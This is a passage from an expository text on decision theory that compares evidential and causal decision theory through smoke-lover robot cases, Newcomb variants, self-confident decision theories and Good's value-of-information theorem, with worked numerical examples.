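One commenter tried to find an example that didn't need such a strange agent. An agent is considering a mission that is worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails, and it initially gives success a probability of 50%. It can first do a calculation that will reduce its payoff by 10 and change this probability to either 1% or 99%. Calculating first and going ahead only if the answer is 99% is worth 0.5 × (0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000) − 10 = 34.5. Going ahead without calculating is worth −450. The commenter argued that EDT can't recommend always calculating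 first. If it did, an agent that found itself going ahead would infer that it must have calculated and got 99%, so going ahead would look worth 89, and it would skip the calculation.

Demski answered that EDT conditions on everything the agent knows, including the fact that it hasn't done the calculation yet. An agent that occasionally explores by going ahead without calculating would also see that this usually turns out badly. The commenter later agreed that the example rested on a confusion, but still thought it gave an idea of how badly designed an agent must be before EDT and CDT recommend different actions. An agent that hasn't finished thinking usually knows that it hasn't, whereas the robots' problem requires something that influences the choice without affecting the agent's beliefs at all.

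### A case that reverses the verdict

In another comment under the essay, Johannes Treutlein used the same kind of robot to construct a case against CDT. The hunter still destroys only smoke-lovers, but the robots no longer care about survival. Smoking gives smoke-lovers 10 units of pleasure and later makes them ill, which subtracts 100 units if they are still alive. The other robots value smoking at −100 whatever happens.

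| | If the hunter destroys it | If the hunter spares it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | +10 | −90 |
| Other robot smokes | −100 | −100 |
| Either abstains | 0 | 0 |

A smoke-lover should smoke if it is certain that the hunter will destroy it, and every smoke-lover is on the hunter's list. But a CDT smoke-lover gives only a 0.5 probability to being on the list. It values smoking at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40, so it abstains and misses 10 units of pleasure. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers would choose to smoke. If it smokes, it is almost certain to be one, so it values smoking at about +10 and smokes.

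EDT doesn't guarantee this result if the robots explore as they did in the first case. If smoke-lovers never smoked except when exploring, smoking wouldn't be evidence of a robot's type. An EDT smoke-lover would then also value smoking at −40 and abstain, so this pattern is consistent too. But EDT at least allows the better pattern, which CDT rules out when there are equal numbers of each type.

Treutlein's example is a problem for the idea that CDT imitates an agent with full self-knowledge. A smoke-lover that knew its type would smoke in both cases. A CDT agent smokes in the first case without needing to know whether the hunter will come, because smoking is better for a smoke-lover either way. In the second case it does need to know this, and CDT doesn't count the agent's choice as evidence.

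Another commenter defended CDT by retelling the example as a story. A kingdom has good and evil people, who may not know which they are. A magic sword guides a good person to heroic deeds, which good people value at +10 and evil people at 0. It gives an evil person a terrible lifelong itch, which everyone values at −100. A good person values taking the sword at +10 if they are good and −90 if they are evil, as in Treutlein's table. If half the population is evil, a good person who follows CDT values taking the sword at −40 and so doesn't take it. The commenter thought this was clearly right, because someone who might well be evil shouldn't risk a lifetime of itching.

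Most of us would expect to do better than this by noticing how we feel. A good person might feel a warm glow at the thought of heroic deeds and conclude that they are good. The commenter called this feeling "side-channel information", meaning information that the problem statement doesn't give the agent. People without introspection wouldn't have it, and the commenter thought they should leave the sword.

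The sword's defender judges the choice by what the person believes, and a person who thinks they have a 50% chance of being evil has good reason to be careful. Treutlein's argument relies instead on the fact that the person's decision module already uses a good person's utilities. An evil person's module would never produce the figure of +10. The two sides disagree about whether a choice can be rational because it responds to a fact that the agent's beliefs don't include.

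### Proposed repairs

Treutlein thought that the trouble came from a mismatch in the robots' calculations. An EDT smoke-lover considers the possibility that it isn't a smoke-lover, but values the outcome using a smoke-lover's utilities. An agent that is consistently unsure of its utility function would use the utilities of the type it is imagining:

E(U | a) = P(S₁ | a) × E(U₁ | S₁, a) + P(S₂ | a) × E(U₂ | S₂, a)

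Here S₁ and S₂ are the two types, and U₁ and U₂ are their utility functions. Robots of both types would now get the same numbers and make the same choice, so the choice would provide no evidence of their type, and the desire for good news couldn't distort it.

The drawback is that the robots no longer act on their own preferences. In the hunter's first case, with equal numbers of each type, smoking is worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining is worth −50, so all robots smoke, including those that dislike paying for it. In Treutlein's case, smoking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, so all robots abstain and smoke-lovers again miss their 10 units. The formula suits an agent whose decision module has no more information than its world-model, but these robots' decision modules have more.

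Demski suggested a different rule, which compares each act with its alternative while keeping the agent's probable type fixed. The "gain" of an act is

Gain(a) = E(U | a) − E(U | a, do(not a))

The second term is the value of doing the opposite of a, with a still taken as evidence about the agent's type. In the hunter's first case, whatever a smoke-lover's probability of being on the list, it is better off by 10 if it smokes. The gain is therefore +10 for smoking and −10 for abstaining, so it smokes.

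Demski thought the rule would also recommend smoking in Treutlein's case, but Treutlein found a mistake. If q is the probability of being a smoke-lover given abstaining, the gain from abstaining is 0 − [10q − 90(1 − q)] = 90 − 100q. The gain from smoking is at most 10, so the rule recommends abstaining whenever q is below 0.8. With equal numbers of each type, q is about 0.5 if smoke-lovers abstain and lower if they smoke, so the gain from abstaining is at least 40. Demski accepted the correction. Treutlein also compared the rule to Ralph Wedgwood's Benchmark Theory, and suspected that it could lead an agent to prefer A to B and B to C, but not A to C.

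Demski then revised the proposal. An agent should choose an act only if that act still has the best expected effects once the agent takes its own choice as evidence:

a* must maximize E(U | do(a), the agent chose a*) over all available acts a

Demski wanted a new rule because EDT treats evidence as if it were influence, while CDT avoids this mistake by ignoring the evidence. The new rule uses the evidence from the act the agent actually chooses, then compares all the acts by their causal effects. Demski later recognized it as a form of Jeffrey's ratifiability test.

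In the hunter's first case, the rule gives the right answer for both types. A smoke-lover that has chosen to abstain would still be 10 better off smoking, so only smoking passes the test. The other robots would always be 1 better off abstaining. In Treutlein's case, smoking passes for a smoke-lover, since choosing it makes the robot almost certain that the hunter will come. But abstaining also passes, because a smoke-lover that has chosen to abstain gives itself at most a 0.5 probability of being on the list, which makes smoking look too dangerous.

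A more ordinary example of Demski's has the same structure. An absent-minded football fan can't remember their favorite team, but they know that the team mugs they buy on impulse are almost always the right ones. To use illustrative numbers, suppose there are four teams, the right mug is worth +10 and a wrong one −10, and the fan's impulses are right 90% of the time. CDT gives each mug a 0.25 probability of being right, so a mug is worth 2.5 − 7.5 = −5 and the fan buys nothing. EDT values whichever mug the fan buys at 9 − 1 = +8. Under the revised rule, buying any of the four mugs passes the test, and so does buying nothing.

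The rule therefore narrows the options without always picking one. If the agent then chose the remaining option with the highest expected value, it could again favor an option only because choosing it would be good news. Demski illustrated this by adding to Treutlein's case that smoke-lovers hate being smoke-lovers and value it at −1,000. A smoke-lover that chooses to smoke expects 10 − 1,000 = −990. If it abstains and keeps a 0.5 probability of being a smoke-lover, it expects −500. Abstaining looks much better, but the robot is a smoke-lover whatever it does. Demski concluded that the agent should compare the remaining options causally, but this requires some probability of being a smoke-lover, and the agent's choice affects that probability too, so the problem of choosing between the options returns.

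### Self-confident decision theories

Isaacs and Levinstein take a more radical approach. They let the decision theory use facts that the agent never learns, instead of asking how an agent could learn about itself from its choice. They call a fact "luminous" if an agent can know it whenever it is true, and argue that the parts of an agent's decision situation, which are its credences, utilities and available acts, are not luminous. For example, nobody can feel the difference between a credence of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358.

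The argument starts with an example in which Jane has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain, but thinks there is only a 50% chance that this is her credence. Someone offers her a bet in which she wins $2 if her credence in rain is not 0.5 and loses $1 if it is. The expected gain is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50, so according to standard theories, she should accept. But because her credence is 0.5, she would lose $1.

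If Jane had lost a bet about the rain itself, that would have been bad luck, because someone with the same credences and utilities could have won it on a dry day. But nobody with Jane's credences could win the bet about her credences. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore propose a principle called Anti-Futility, which forbids choosing A over B if A must turn out worse than B for anyone in that exact decision situation. This is stronger than the usual rule against dominated options, which applies only if A is worse in every state the agent considers possible. Jane considers it possible that her credence isn't 0.5, so the usual rule doesn't forbid her bet.

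A self-confident decision theory satisfies the principle in four steps:

1. Describe each possible world ω by the credences c, utilities u and available acts A that the agent has in it. Call this triple d(ω).
2. Group together the worlds that have the same triple.
3. Take the agent's actual credences and condition them on the group that contains the actual world: c*(·) = c(· | D = d(ω)).
4. Apply CDT or EDT as usual, but with c* in place of c.

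The third step does not require the agent to know which group is the right one. Her actual credences, utilities and acts determine both the group and c*, just as they determine what any standard theory recommends. Jane still believes there is a 50% chance that her credence in rain is not 0.5. But her choice depends on c*, which gives that possibility a probability of zero, so she refuses the bet.

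Under this construction, smoke-lovers smoke in both of the robots' problems, whether they run self-confident CDT or self-confident EDT, and the other robots abstain. The utility function is part of the decision situation, and only a smoke-lover values smoking at +10, so conditional on its actual utilities, a smoke-lover is certain to be on the hunter's list. It values smoking at −90 and abstaining at −100 in the first problem, and smoking at +10 and abstaining at 0 in Treutlein's. Similarly, a good person in the kingdom would take the sword without knowing why.

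### The case for self-confidence

Standard agents can lose money even when nobody knows anything they don't. In another example from Isaacs and Levinstein, Jane's credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4. She thinks the two are equally likely and that her credence is unrelated to the weather. In every possible world, a bookmaker offers her the same two bets for 25 cents each. The first pays $1 if it rains and her credence is low, and the second pays $1 if it stays dry and her credence is high.

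If Jane's credence is high, she thinks the first bet has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of paying and the second 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. She buys only the first, which can't pay because her credence isn't low. If her credence is low, the probabilities are reversed, so she buys only the second, which can't pay either. She loses 25 cents in both cases. The bookmaker doesn't need to know her credence, because the offer is always the same.

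A self-confident Jane would buy exactly the bets the standard Jane turns down. With a high credence, she gives the first bet a probability of zero and the second a probability of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. She pays 25 cents for a bet she values at 40 cents, and wins if the day is dry.

Isaacs and Levinstein also argue that an ordinary agent should want to be self-confident, at least when its acts and the state of the world are independent. They rely on a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which people usually interpret as saying that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation:

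Σ c(E) × max EU(a | E) ≥ max EU(a)

The sum covers a set of possibilities E, exactly one of which is true. On the left, the agent chooses the best act using its credences conditional on the true possibility, and on the right, using its unconditional credences. The theorem requires only that the choice depend on the correct conditional credences, not that the agent learn anything. In the first bet, Jane expects to gain $0.50 by accepting. If her choice could depend on whether her credence really was 0.5, she would accept only when she was going to win, and the expected gain would be 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = $1.

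This result shows that the conditional version of a particular credence function does better in expectation, as calculated with that function. It doesn't follow that Jane expects the conditional version of "my credence function, whatever it is" to do better, because she might have a different credence function in some of the worlds she considers possible.

The theorem's more serious limit is that it assumes acts are independent of the state of the world, and EDT and CDT give different advice only when they are not. When acts are evidence about the state, EDT agents sometimes prefer to avoid free information, so they may also prefer not to be self-confident. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that credences conditional on true information are at least as accurate in expectation, so they can't credibly be worse for making decisions, and that if EDT or CDT implies otherwise, that counts against the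 theory. But an EDT agent has no reason to accept this, since it may value an option for the news it would bring, and more accurate credences could make that news worse.

Their argument from design does not depend on the theorem. Suppose we are building a robot servant called Hal. We lack the materials to make him certain of his own credences, utilities and options, but we can give him any rule for turning these into acts. A self-confident rule would give Hal the benefits of the self-knowledge that we couldn't give him directly. It would be odd to want this for Hal but not for ourselves.

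### What it costs

A self-confident agent may not understand its own behavior. If someone offers it a nickel to bet its life that it is in the decision situation it is actually in, it will accept, even if it thinks its survival very unlikely. It may expect to die and have no idea why it took the bet. What guides this agent does not meet the philosopher Frank Jackson's requirement that a guide to action be present to the agent's mind in some way.

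Isaacs and Levinstein respond that standard theories have already lost this advantage. An agent can be confident of rain without knowing how confident it is. Whether it should bet on rain at even odds depends on its credence, so it can't tell what EDT or CDT recommends. An agent may also not know what its options are. They describe John, who sees $100 on the sidewalk and bends down to pick it up, but his back gives out and he spends three days in the hospital. Picking up the money was not one of his available acts, though he thought it was. Standard theories rank the acts an agent can actually perform, regardless of which acts it believes it can perform.

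The comparison only partly supports them. A standard theory may be hard to follow for an agent that doesn't know its own credences, but its recommendations will usually seem sensible to an agent that knows them roughly, whereas the nickel bet seems insane to the agent that takes it.

But self-confident theories are sometimes easier to follow. Isaacs and Levinstein return to Paul and the button that kills all psychopaths, and suppose that he doesn't know whether he would prefer a world without them. In a version with made-up numbers, he thinks there is a 0.2 probability that he has this preference. He also thinks that 20% of people with the preference are psychopaths, compared with 5% of all people. In fact he has the preference, and his utilities are the same as in the earlier example. Standard CDT still values pressing at +4.5, but self-confident CDT conditions on his preference, which gives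 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12.

Paul can tell that he shouldn't press without knowing his preference. If he has it, he is too likely to be a psychopath, and if he lacks it, he has no wish to kill psychopaths. Under standard CDT, he would have to know what he wanted before he could tell what to do.

"Agents That Do Not Know Their Own Decision Theory" gives a similar example for EDT. Susan enjoys any cigarette, but doesn't know whether she prefers Camels or Marlboros. Someone offers her a Camel. She thinks one of these preferences goes with a condition that causes cancer, but isn't sure which one her own credences link to it. She actually prefers Camels and associates that preference with the condition, so standard EDT recommends refusing. Under self-confident EDT, her actual preference is already fixed, so accepting the Camel is no further evidence about it. Smoking is better whichever brand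 she prefers, and she can work this out too.

Both examples assume that the act is evidence of the hidden condition only through the agent's beliefs and desires. If a lesion made Susan's hand reach for the cigarette without affecting what she wanted, conditioning on her utilities wouldn't remove the correlation, and refusing might still be the rational choice under self-confident EDT.

Two other objections are to the very idea that a decision theory can use facts the agent doesn't know. Such a theory could in principle condition on the agent's height, or on everything that is true. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that a decision theory already takes credences, utilities and acts as inputs, but not height. They add that it might be a good idea to build an agent whose acts were sensitive to its height, if we could.

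The second objection comes from philosophers who think that credences are just a way of describing an agent's preferences. On their view, someone who will bet on a claim at any odds is certain of it, so an agent cannot be both uncertain and self-confident. The paper's appendix gives a theorem in reply, which describes such an agent by two rankings, one of how likely things are and one of how desirable they are. The likelihood ranking allows that the agent might have different rankings, while the desirability ranking treats that possibility as if it had probability zero. Together, the two rankings determine a unique set of credences and utilities. But the theorem treats confidence as separate from preference, which the strictest of these philosophers would reject.

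### Adding the procedure

Isaacs and Levinstein include only credences, utilities and available acts in their formal definition of a decision situation. In their informal discussion, they also mention the agent's decision function, which we have been calling its decision procedure. They write that a self-confident agent should pay up to $1 for a bet that pays $1 if it has the decision function it actually has, but this doesn't follow from their formal definition.

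In a constructed example, an EDT agent gives a probability of 0.7 to running CDT. Someone offers it a bet that pays $2 if it runs CDT and loses $1 if it runs EDT. By the agent's credences, the expected gain is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = $1.10, but it is certain to lose because it runs EDT. A CDT agent could have the same credences, utilities and options, and would win the same bet. Under the paper's definition, the two agents are in the same decision situation, so conditioning on that situation leaves the EDT agent's probability of running CDT at 0.7, and it accepts the bet.

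The same gap appears in the source-code version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor rewards agents that run EDT, if we assume that self-confident EDT counts as EDT. Conditioning on credences, utilities and acts leaves the probability of running EDT at 0.5. So in the solution where EDT agents take one box, one-boxing is still evidence of the million, and a self-confident EDT agent takes one box like any other EDT agent.

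We can naturally extend the triple by adding the procedure. If we install EDT in Hal, we can write his decision module so that it also conditions on his running EDT. In the source-code problem, Hal then takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, like the agent whose world-model had a record of its look-ups. Unlike that agent's world-model, Hal's can leave his procedure uncertain throughout.

For EDT, the extension brings back the problem that Soares and Fallenstein raised about agents that are certain of their own acts. An agent's credences, utilities, options and procedure together normally determine what it does. A module that conditions on all four therefore can't evaluate any other act unless it allows for errors, and those errors can distort the values it assigns. Self-confident CDT avoids the problem because it doesn't condition on the act.

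The extension can also lose Hal money. Suppose the predictor reads Hal's code to forecast his act and fills the opaque box only if the code selects one-boxing. The predictor can't foresee random errors. If Hal's module conditions on his procedure, it treats the contents of the box as the same whichever act it considers, so two-boxing always looks better by $1,000. The predictor works this out from the code and leaves the box empty, so Hal gets $1,000. An ordinary EDT agent that was unsure of its procedure could treat one-boxing as evidence that it has the kind of code the predictor rewards. It would then take one box and find the million.

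Demski reached a similar conclusion about EDT agents that know their own policy except for random exploration. These agents take both boxes if the predictor can't foresee the random part, and one box if it can. Two-boxers would say that Hal chose correctly and that the predictor rewards a worse way of reasoning, while one-boxers would say that he lost almost a million dollars by using a true fact about himself.

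## When learning one's type is worth its price

Hal's loss seems to conflict with Good's theorem about the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after learning something rather than before. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, free information never has negative value. An agent that met these assumptions should always accept a free report on its own type, and would only have to decide how much to pay for one that wasn't free. But some agents don't meet them, and an EDT agent may even pay to avoid the report.

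### Good's theorem

To prove the theorem, we can write the value of choosing now and the value of learning first in terms of the possible answers, e:

Choosing now: max over A of Σ P(e) · EU(A | e)

Learning first: Σ P(e) · max over A of EU(A | e)

Here P(e) is the probability of the answer e, and EU(A | e) is the expected utility of act A given that answer. An agent that learns the answer first can choose the best act for it, while an agent that chooses now must use the same act whatever the answer is. For each answer, the best act is at least as good as the one the agent would have chosen without knowing, so learning first is at least as good on average.

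Ahmed and Salow (2017), in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to setting taxes. Suppose the US government wants to maximize total income after tax. It can impose one tax regime on the whole country, or give each state the regime that works best there. The second plan does at least as well in every state, so it does at least as well overall.

Learning its type before choosing has practical value to an agent only if it might choose differently as a result. When an agent is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, its choice doesn't depend on its type, so it gains nothing from learning that it runs EDT, apart from any pleasure it takes in knowing.

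Others had this idea before Good. Skyrms (1990), in *The Value of Knowledge*, describes two manuscript pages from the 1920s in which Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

### Paying to learn one's type

In a constructed example, a perfect predictor will scan an agent tonight and fill the boxes for tomorrow's Newcomb problem. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance that it runs EDT and will take one box, and a 40% chance that it runs CDT and will take both. If it does nothing, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 1,000,000 + 0.4 × 1,000 = $600,400.

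The agent can also bind itself tonight to take one box, at a cost of k. The scan hasn't happened yet, so binding itself would cause the predictor to fill the box. EDT and CDT therefore agree that binding is worth $1,000,000 − k. An agent that doesn't know its type should bind itself if k is less than $399,600.

Suppose the agent can learn its type before deciding whether to bind itself, and that learning it won't change which boxes it would take tomorrow. If it runs EDT, it can do nothing and still get the million. If it runs CDT, it should bind itself as long as k is less than $999,000, because it would otherwise get only $1,000. The expected payoff of learning first is 0.6 × 1,000,000 + 0.4 × (1,000,000 − k) = 1,000,000 − 0.4k.

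| Cost of binding (k) | Best choice without knowing its type | Expected value without knowing | Expected value with learning first | Value of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Bind | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| $100,000 | Bind | $900,000 | $960,000 | $60,000 |
| $399,600 | Either | $600,400 | $840,160 | $239,760 |
| $700,000 | Do nothing | $600,400 | $720,000 | $119,600 |
| $999,000 | Do nothing | $600,400 | $600,400 | $0 |

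When the cost of binding, k, is at most $399,600, learning is worth 0.6k, because there is a 60% chance that it saves the agent an unnecessary payment. From there up to $999,000, learning is worth $399,600 − 0.4k, because an agent that would otherwise do nothing can bind itself if it learns that this is worthwhile. The information is most valuable at k = $399,600, where an agent without it is indifferent between binding itself and doing nothing. It is worthless if binding is free or costs at least $999,000.

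The agent could get the same benefit without learning its type by hiring a firm to read its code and bind it only if the code runs CDT. This would also be worth 1,000,000 − 0.4k before the firm's fee. Ahmed and Salow think the more basic principle is that agents should make their acts depend on the answer to a question whenever they can do so freely, whether or not they ever learn the answer. The agent can't do worse by its own standards, because its new options include doing the same thing whatever the answer is. In their view, looking before choosing is good advice only when it is a way to make one's acts depend on the answer.

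### What the theorem assumes

Skyrms lists several assumptions behind Good's proof. The proof assumes that learning doesn't change the situation. He recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is, which uses it up. The proof also assumes that the agent expects to update its beliefs by conditioning on what it learns. A prisoner shouldn't look at evidence if his captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he sees. Finally, the agent must expect to choose the best act afterwards, unlike a compulsive loser who interprets the evidence correctly and then picks the worst option.

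An agent that doesn't know its own decision procedure can't take this last assumption for granted. Suppose binding costs $100,000, and the agent assigns probability s to failing to bind itself if it learns that it runs CDT. Learning first is worth $960,000 − $359,600s, compared with $900,000 for binding itself immediately. If s is more than about 0.17, the agent should bind itself without first learning its decision procedure.

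The information doesn't have to be a fact that the agent learns with certainty. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the theorem to agents that update on uncertain evidence. Skyrms extends it further, to changes of belief that come from thinking alone, provided that the agent trusts the process:

P(q | P_later = p*) = p*(q)

This means the agent would adopt its later probabilities now if it knew them. An agent that has its own code but hasn't worked out what the code does can therefore benefit from working it out, if thinking uses no time or other resources.

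Ulysses doesn't meet this condition before he hears the Sirens. He expects their song to convince him that the rocks are harmless, but he doesn't think being convinced would be a reason to believe it. The people in Bodner and Prelec's model who take their own flattering acts at face value don't meet it either. Skyrms notes that the condition rules out ways of deliberating that an agent designs to produce good news.

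Ahmed and Salow question the less obvious assumption that the possible pieces of evidence never overlap. They imagine a clock with 60 unmarked positions and a single hand. A person who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position. For 60 cents, the person can buy a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd, or one that pays $1 if it is even. If the hand is at 53, the person learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so they buy the bet on even and lose. They would lose in the same way wherever the hand was, so they would do better not to look.

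The example works only if the person can't tell exactly what evidence they have. If they knew that their evidence was "52 to 54", they could infer that the hand was at 53. Some philosophers think people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow reply that this is far from obvious, so a theorem that depends on it isn't obvious either. An agent investigating its type could face the same problem if it can identify its own credences and utilities only roughly through introspection.

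The theorem also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. But most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Suppose a ticket numbered from 1 to 100 determines the prizes, and ticket 1 gives nothing in either gamble for $5 million. Learning that the number is 11 or lower would make the two choices identical, so it could overturn one of these preferences. Anyone who thinks these preferences are rational has to accept that avoiding free information can be rational too.

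### Paying not to learn one's type

An agent can satisfy Good's conditions about updating and maximizing and still pay not to learn its type. In the earlier example, a predictor reads an agent's source code and puts the million in the opaque box if the agent runs EDT, whatever the agent then does. The agent thinks it equally likely that it runs EDT or CDT. We use the solution in which EDT agents aim to take one box and CDT agents aim to take both, with a 5% chance of error.

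A planner who wants the agent to get as much money as possible, but doesn't know its type either, would want it to learn its type. Without a report on its type, the agent can expect $1,000,050 if it runs EDT and $950 if it runs CDT, for an average of $500,500. After a report, even an EDT agent takes both boxes, because its choice no longer gives it any evidence about what is in them. The agent then gets $1,001,000 if it runs EDT and $1,000 if it runs CDT, for an average of $501,000. The report is therefore worth $500 to the planner if the agent makes no mistakes once it knows its type, or $450 if it still has a 5% chance of error.

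An EDT agent that is about to choose would instead pay up to $449,000 not to hear the report. Taking one box immediately would be strong evidence that it runs EDT, so it values doing so at 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000. If it listens to the report, it will take both boxes whatever it hears. It currently thinks it is equally likely to hear that it runs EDT or CDT, so it values listening at $501,000.

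Since the agent runs EDT, the million is already in the box. If it listened, it would get $1,001,000. If it pays the full $449,000 and takes one box, it is left with $551,000. The agent cares only about money and has no self-image to protect, unlike people who avoid finding out how their choices affect others.

The agent and the planner start from the same probabilities but disagree because the agent treats refusing the report and taking one box as a single act, and conditions on both parts. Suppose instead that the agent first decides whether to listen to the report, and that agents of both types refuse equally often, so refusing is no evidence of the agent's type. If it conditions only on its next act, it values refusing at $500,500 and listening at $501,000, as the planner does, so it listens. If it conditions on its whole policy, it again values refusing and then taking one box at $950,000.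 These are the two versions of sequential EDT that Everitt and colleagues describe.

Refusing may also be evidence of the agent's type. Suppose that EDT agents aim to refuse and CDT agents aim to listen, again with a 5% chance of error, independent of any later error. The probability of running EDT is then 0.95 for an agent that refuses and 0.05 for one that listens. Refusing is worth 0.95 × 1,000,050 + 0.05 × 950 = $950,095, and listening is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = $51,000. Even an EDT agent that conditions only on its next act would now pay up to $899,095 to avoid the report. A CDT agent still listens, because it doesn't count its refusal as evidence and so still values listening at $500 more than refusing.

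This pattern is self-consistent, but so is another. If agents of both types aim to listen, both refuse only by mistake and at the same rate. Refusing is then no evidence of an agent's type, so an EDT agent that conditions only on its next act prefers to listen. So whether an EDT agent avoids the report can depend on what it believes other agents like it do.

The agent has no reason to avoid the report if the predictor tracks its act instead of its procedure. Suppose the predictor is 95% reliable about what agents of either type will do, whether or not they know their type. An EDT agent that has learned its type still values one-boxing at $950,000 and two-boxing at $51,000, so it takes one box as before. The report is worth nothing to the agent, so it wouldn't pay to avoid reading it, although it would pay to avoid seeing inside the box.

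### Evidential agents that refuse to look

Skyrms imagines an experimenter who offers the agent a free look inside the opaque box, and whose predictions are just as accurate for people who receive this offer. Once an EDT agent has looked, its choice is no longer evidence of what is inside, so it will take both boxes whatever it sees. But before it looks, the agent treats taking both boxes as a sign that the experimenter left the opaque box empty, so it refuses the offer. Skyrms credits Adams and Rosenkrantz (1980), and his own work two years later, with the discovery that Good's theorem fails for EDT.

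Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, calculates how much an EDT agent would pay to avoid looking when the predictor is 90% reliable. Staying ignorant and taking one box is worth $900,000, while looking and taking both is worth $101,000, so the agent would pay up to $799,000. An altruistic EDT agent could have a similar reason not to learn how its choices correlate with those of other agents.

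Schwarz argues in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the proof goes wrong by using the same probability for each answer whether or not the agent looks. The box is much more likely to be empty when an EDT agent looks than when it doesn't. Suppose the agent is sure it will refuse to look and take one box, and so is nearly sure the million is there. Good's formula then values looking at close to $1,001,000, although an agent that looked would probably find the box empty and get $1,000.

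Skyrms uses this result against the ratifiability defence of EDT. According to that defence, an agent that has decided to take one box should treat its decision as evidence, recalculate and take both. But knowledge of its decision is free information, which EDT doesn't always recommend using. An EDT agent may expect to do worse if it recalculates. Skyrms concludes that adding a ratifiability requirement is inconsistent with maximizing expected utility as EDT defines it.

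A CDT agent, on the other hand, usually has good reason to use the information that its own deliberation produces. Skyrms thinks this comes close to explaining why it should deliberate until it reaches an equilibrium. It doesn't fully explain it, because deliberation can prevent the agent from acting at all. He gives an example with three shells, in which a very good predictor has placed money according to its prediction:

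| | Money under shell 1 | Money under shell 2 | Money under shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Predicted shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $100 |
| Predicted shell 3 | $0 | $200 | $20 |

The agent will be shot if it tries to choose at random, and gets nothing if it can't decide. Suppose it is almost equally inclined towards shells 2 and 3. If it chooses immediately, shell 2 is worth about 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 200 = $105. If it keeps deliberating, leaning towards either shell makes the other look better, so it never settles on one. Here, learning about its own inclinations may make the agent lose its chance to choose. The only equilibrium choice is shell 1, which is worth ten cents.

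### Causal agents that refuse to look

Skyrms argues that Good's theorem holds for CDT as long as the information doesn't change how much the agent values each outcome, or how likely each outcome is given the act and the state of the world. But Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic acts and the value of evidence in causal decision theory*, argues that CDT can also recommend avoiding free evidence. This can happen when an act is evidence of something it doesn't cause, and that evidence would influence the agent's later choices.

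In a constructed example, a CDT agent faces Newcomb's problem with a 95% reliable predictor. The agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both, so it assigns a probability of 0.5 to the million being in the opaque box. After it chooses, but before it opens the opaque box, someone will offer it $300,000 for that box. If it has taken both boxes, it will think there is only a 5% chance that the million is there and will sell, ending up with $301,000. If it has taken only the opaque box, it will think the chance is 95% and will keep the box, which by its current beliefs is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000. CDT therefore recommends taking one box, so that the agent does not later sell the opaque box too cheaply. If the agent could commit to not selling, taking both boxes would be worth $501,000, and CDT would recommend that instead.

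According to Maher, an agent in this kind of situation may have reason not to use CDT for its later choices. If it knows it will use CDT anyway, CDT can recommend taking one box or avoiding free observations. Maher concludes that CDT never recommends avoiding a free observation if the agent can control its future choices.

An example from Schwarz shows how CDT can recommend not looking. An agent has to choose between a black box and a white box, and can first look out of the window to see if it is raining. A reliable predictor has already forecast whether it will look:

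| | Black box | White box |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted that the agent would look | $1 | $0 |
| Predicted that the agent would not look | $0 | $2 |

The agent thinks both predictions equally likely. If it doesn't look, it will take the white box, which is worth $1. If it looks, it will become confident that the predictor foresaw this, and will take the black box. By its present beliefs, the black box is worth only $0.50, so CDT recommends not looking. The weather has nothing to do with the prizes, so the agent is avoiding the evidence it would get from its own act of looking. If it could bind itself to take the white box, looking would cost it nothing, as we would expect from Maher's conclusion.

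In another of Schwarz's examples, the agent can expect to do better by relying on its type than by getting more information. A psychologist knows which of two boxes the agent is disposed to choose when it has no evidence in favor of either, and has put $1 in that box. Someone who saw this hands the agent a note naming the right box, and the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the note is correct. If the agent doesn't read the note, it is sure to get the dollar, even though it doesn't know its own disposition. If it does read the note, it will follow it and can expect only $0.90.

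Schwarz concludes that Skyrms's argument for CDT is probably fallacious. One problem is that Good's proof assumes that an agent who learns an answer learns nothing else. The agent also learns that it knows the answer, which can matter in itself. For example, someone who learns from a plot summary who the villain of a crime novel is will enjoy the novel less because they know, whoever the villain is.

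### Does avoiding evidence count against a theory?

These examples would count against both EDT and CDT if avoiding free evidence were always irrational. A more useful test is whether agents end up worse off for avoiding it. Wells acknowledges that in Newcomb's problem with a look inside the box, EDT agents usually get richer than CDT agents, even after paying not to look. But he argues that this isn't evidence of better choices, because the predictor gives them better opportunities. He compares the predictor to an observer who puts the million in the box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tended to take one box, one-boxers would be richer on average, but each of them would still have done better by taking both.

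Wells therefore looks for a case in which everyone has the same opportunities and EDT agents still do worse. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent must take the box, either for free or by paying $3,000. A predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay for the box, and controls a light. The light is on if the box contains the check and the predictor expects the agent to take it for free. It is off if the box contains the bill and the predictor expects the agent to pay. In the other two cases, a second coin toss determines whether the light is on. The agent sees the light before choosing unless it pays a $2,000 fee.

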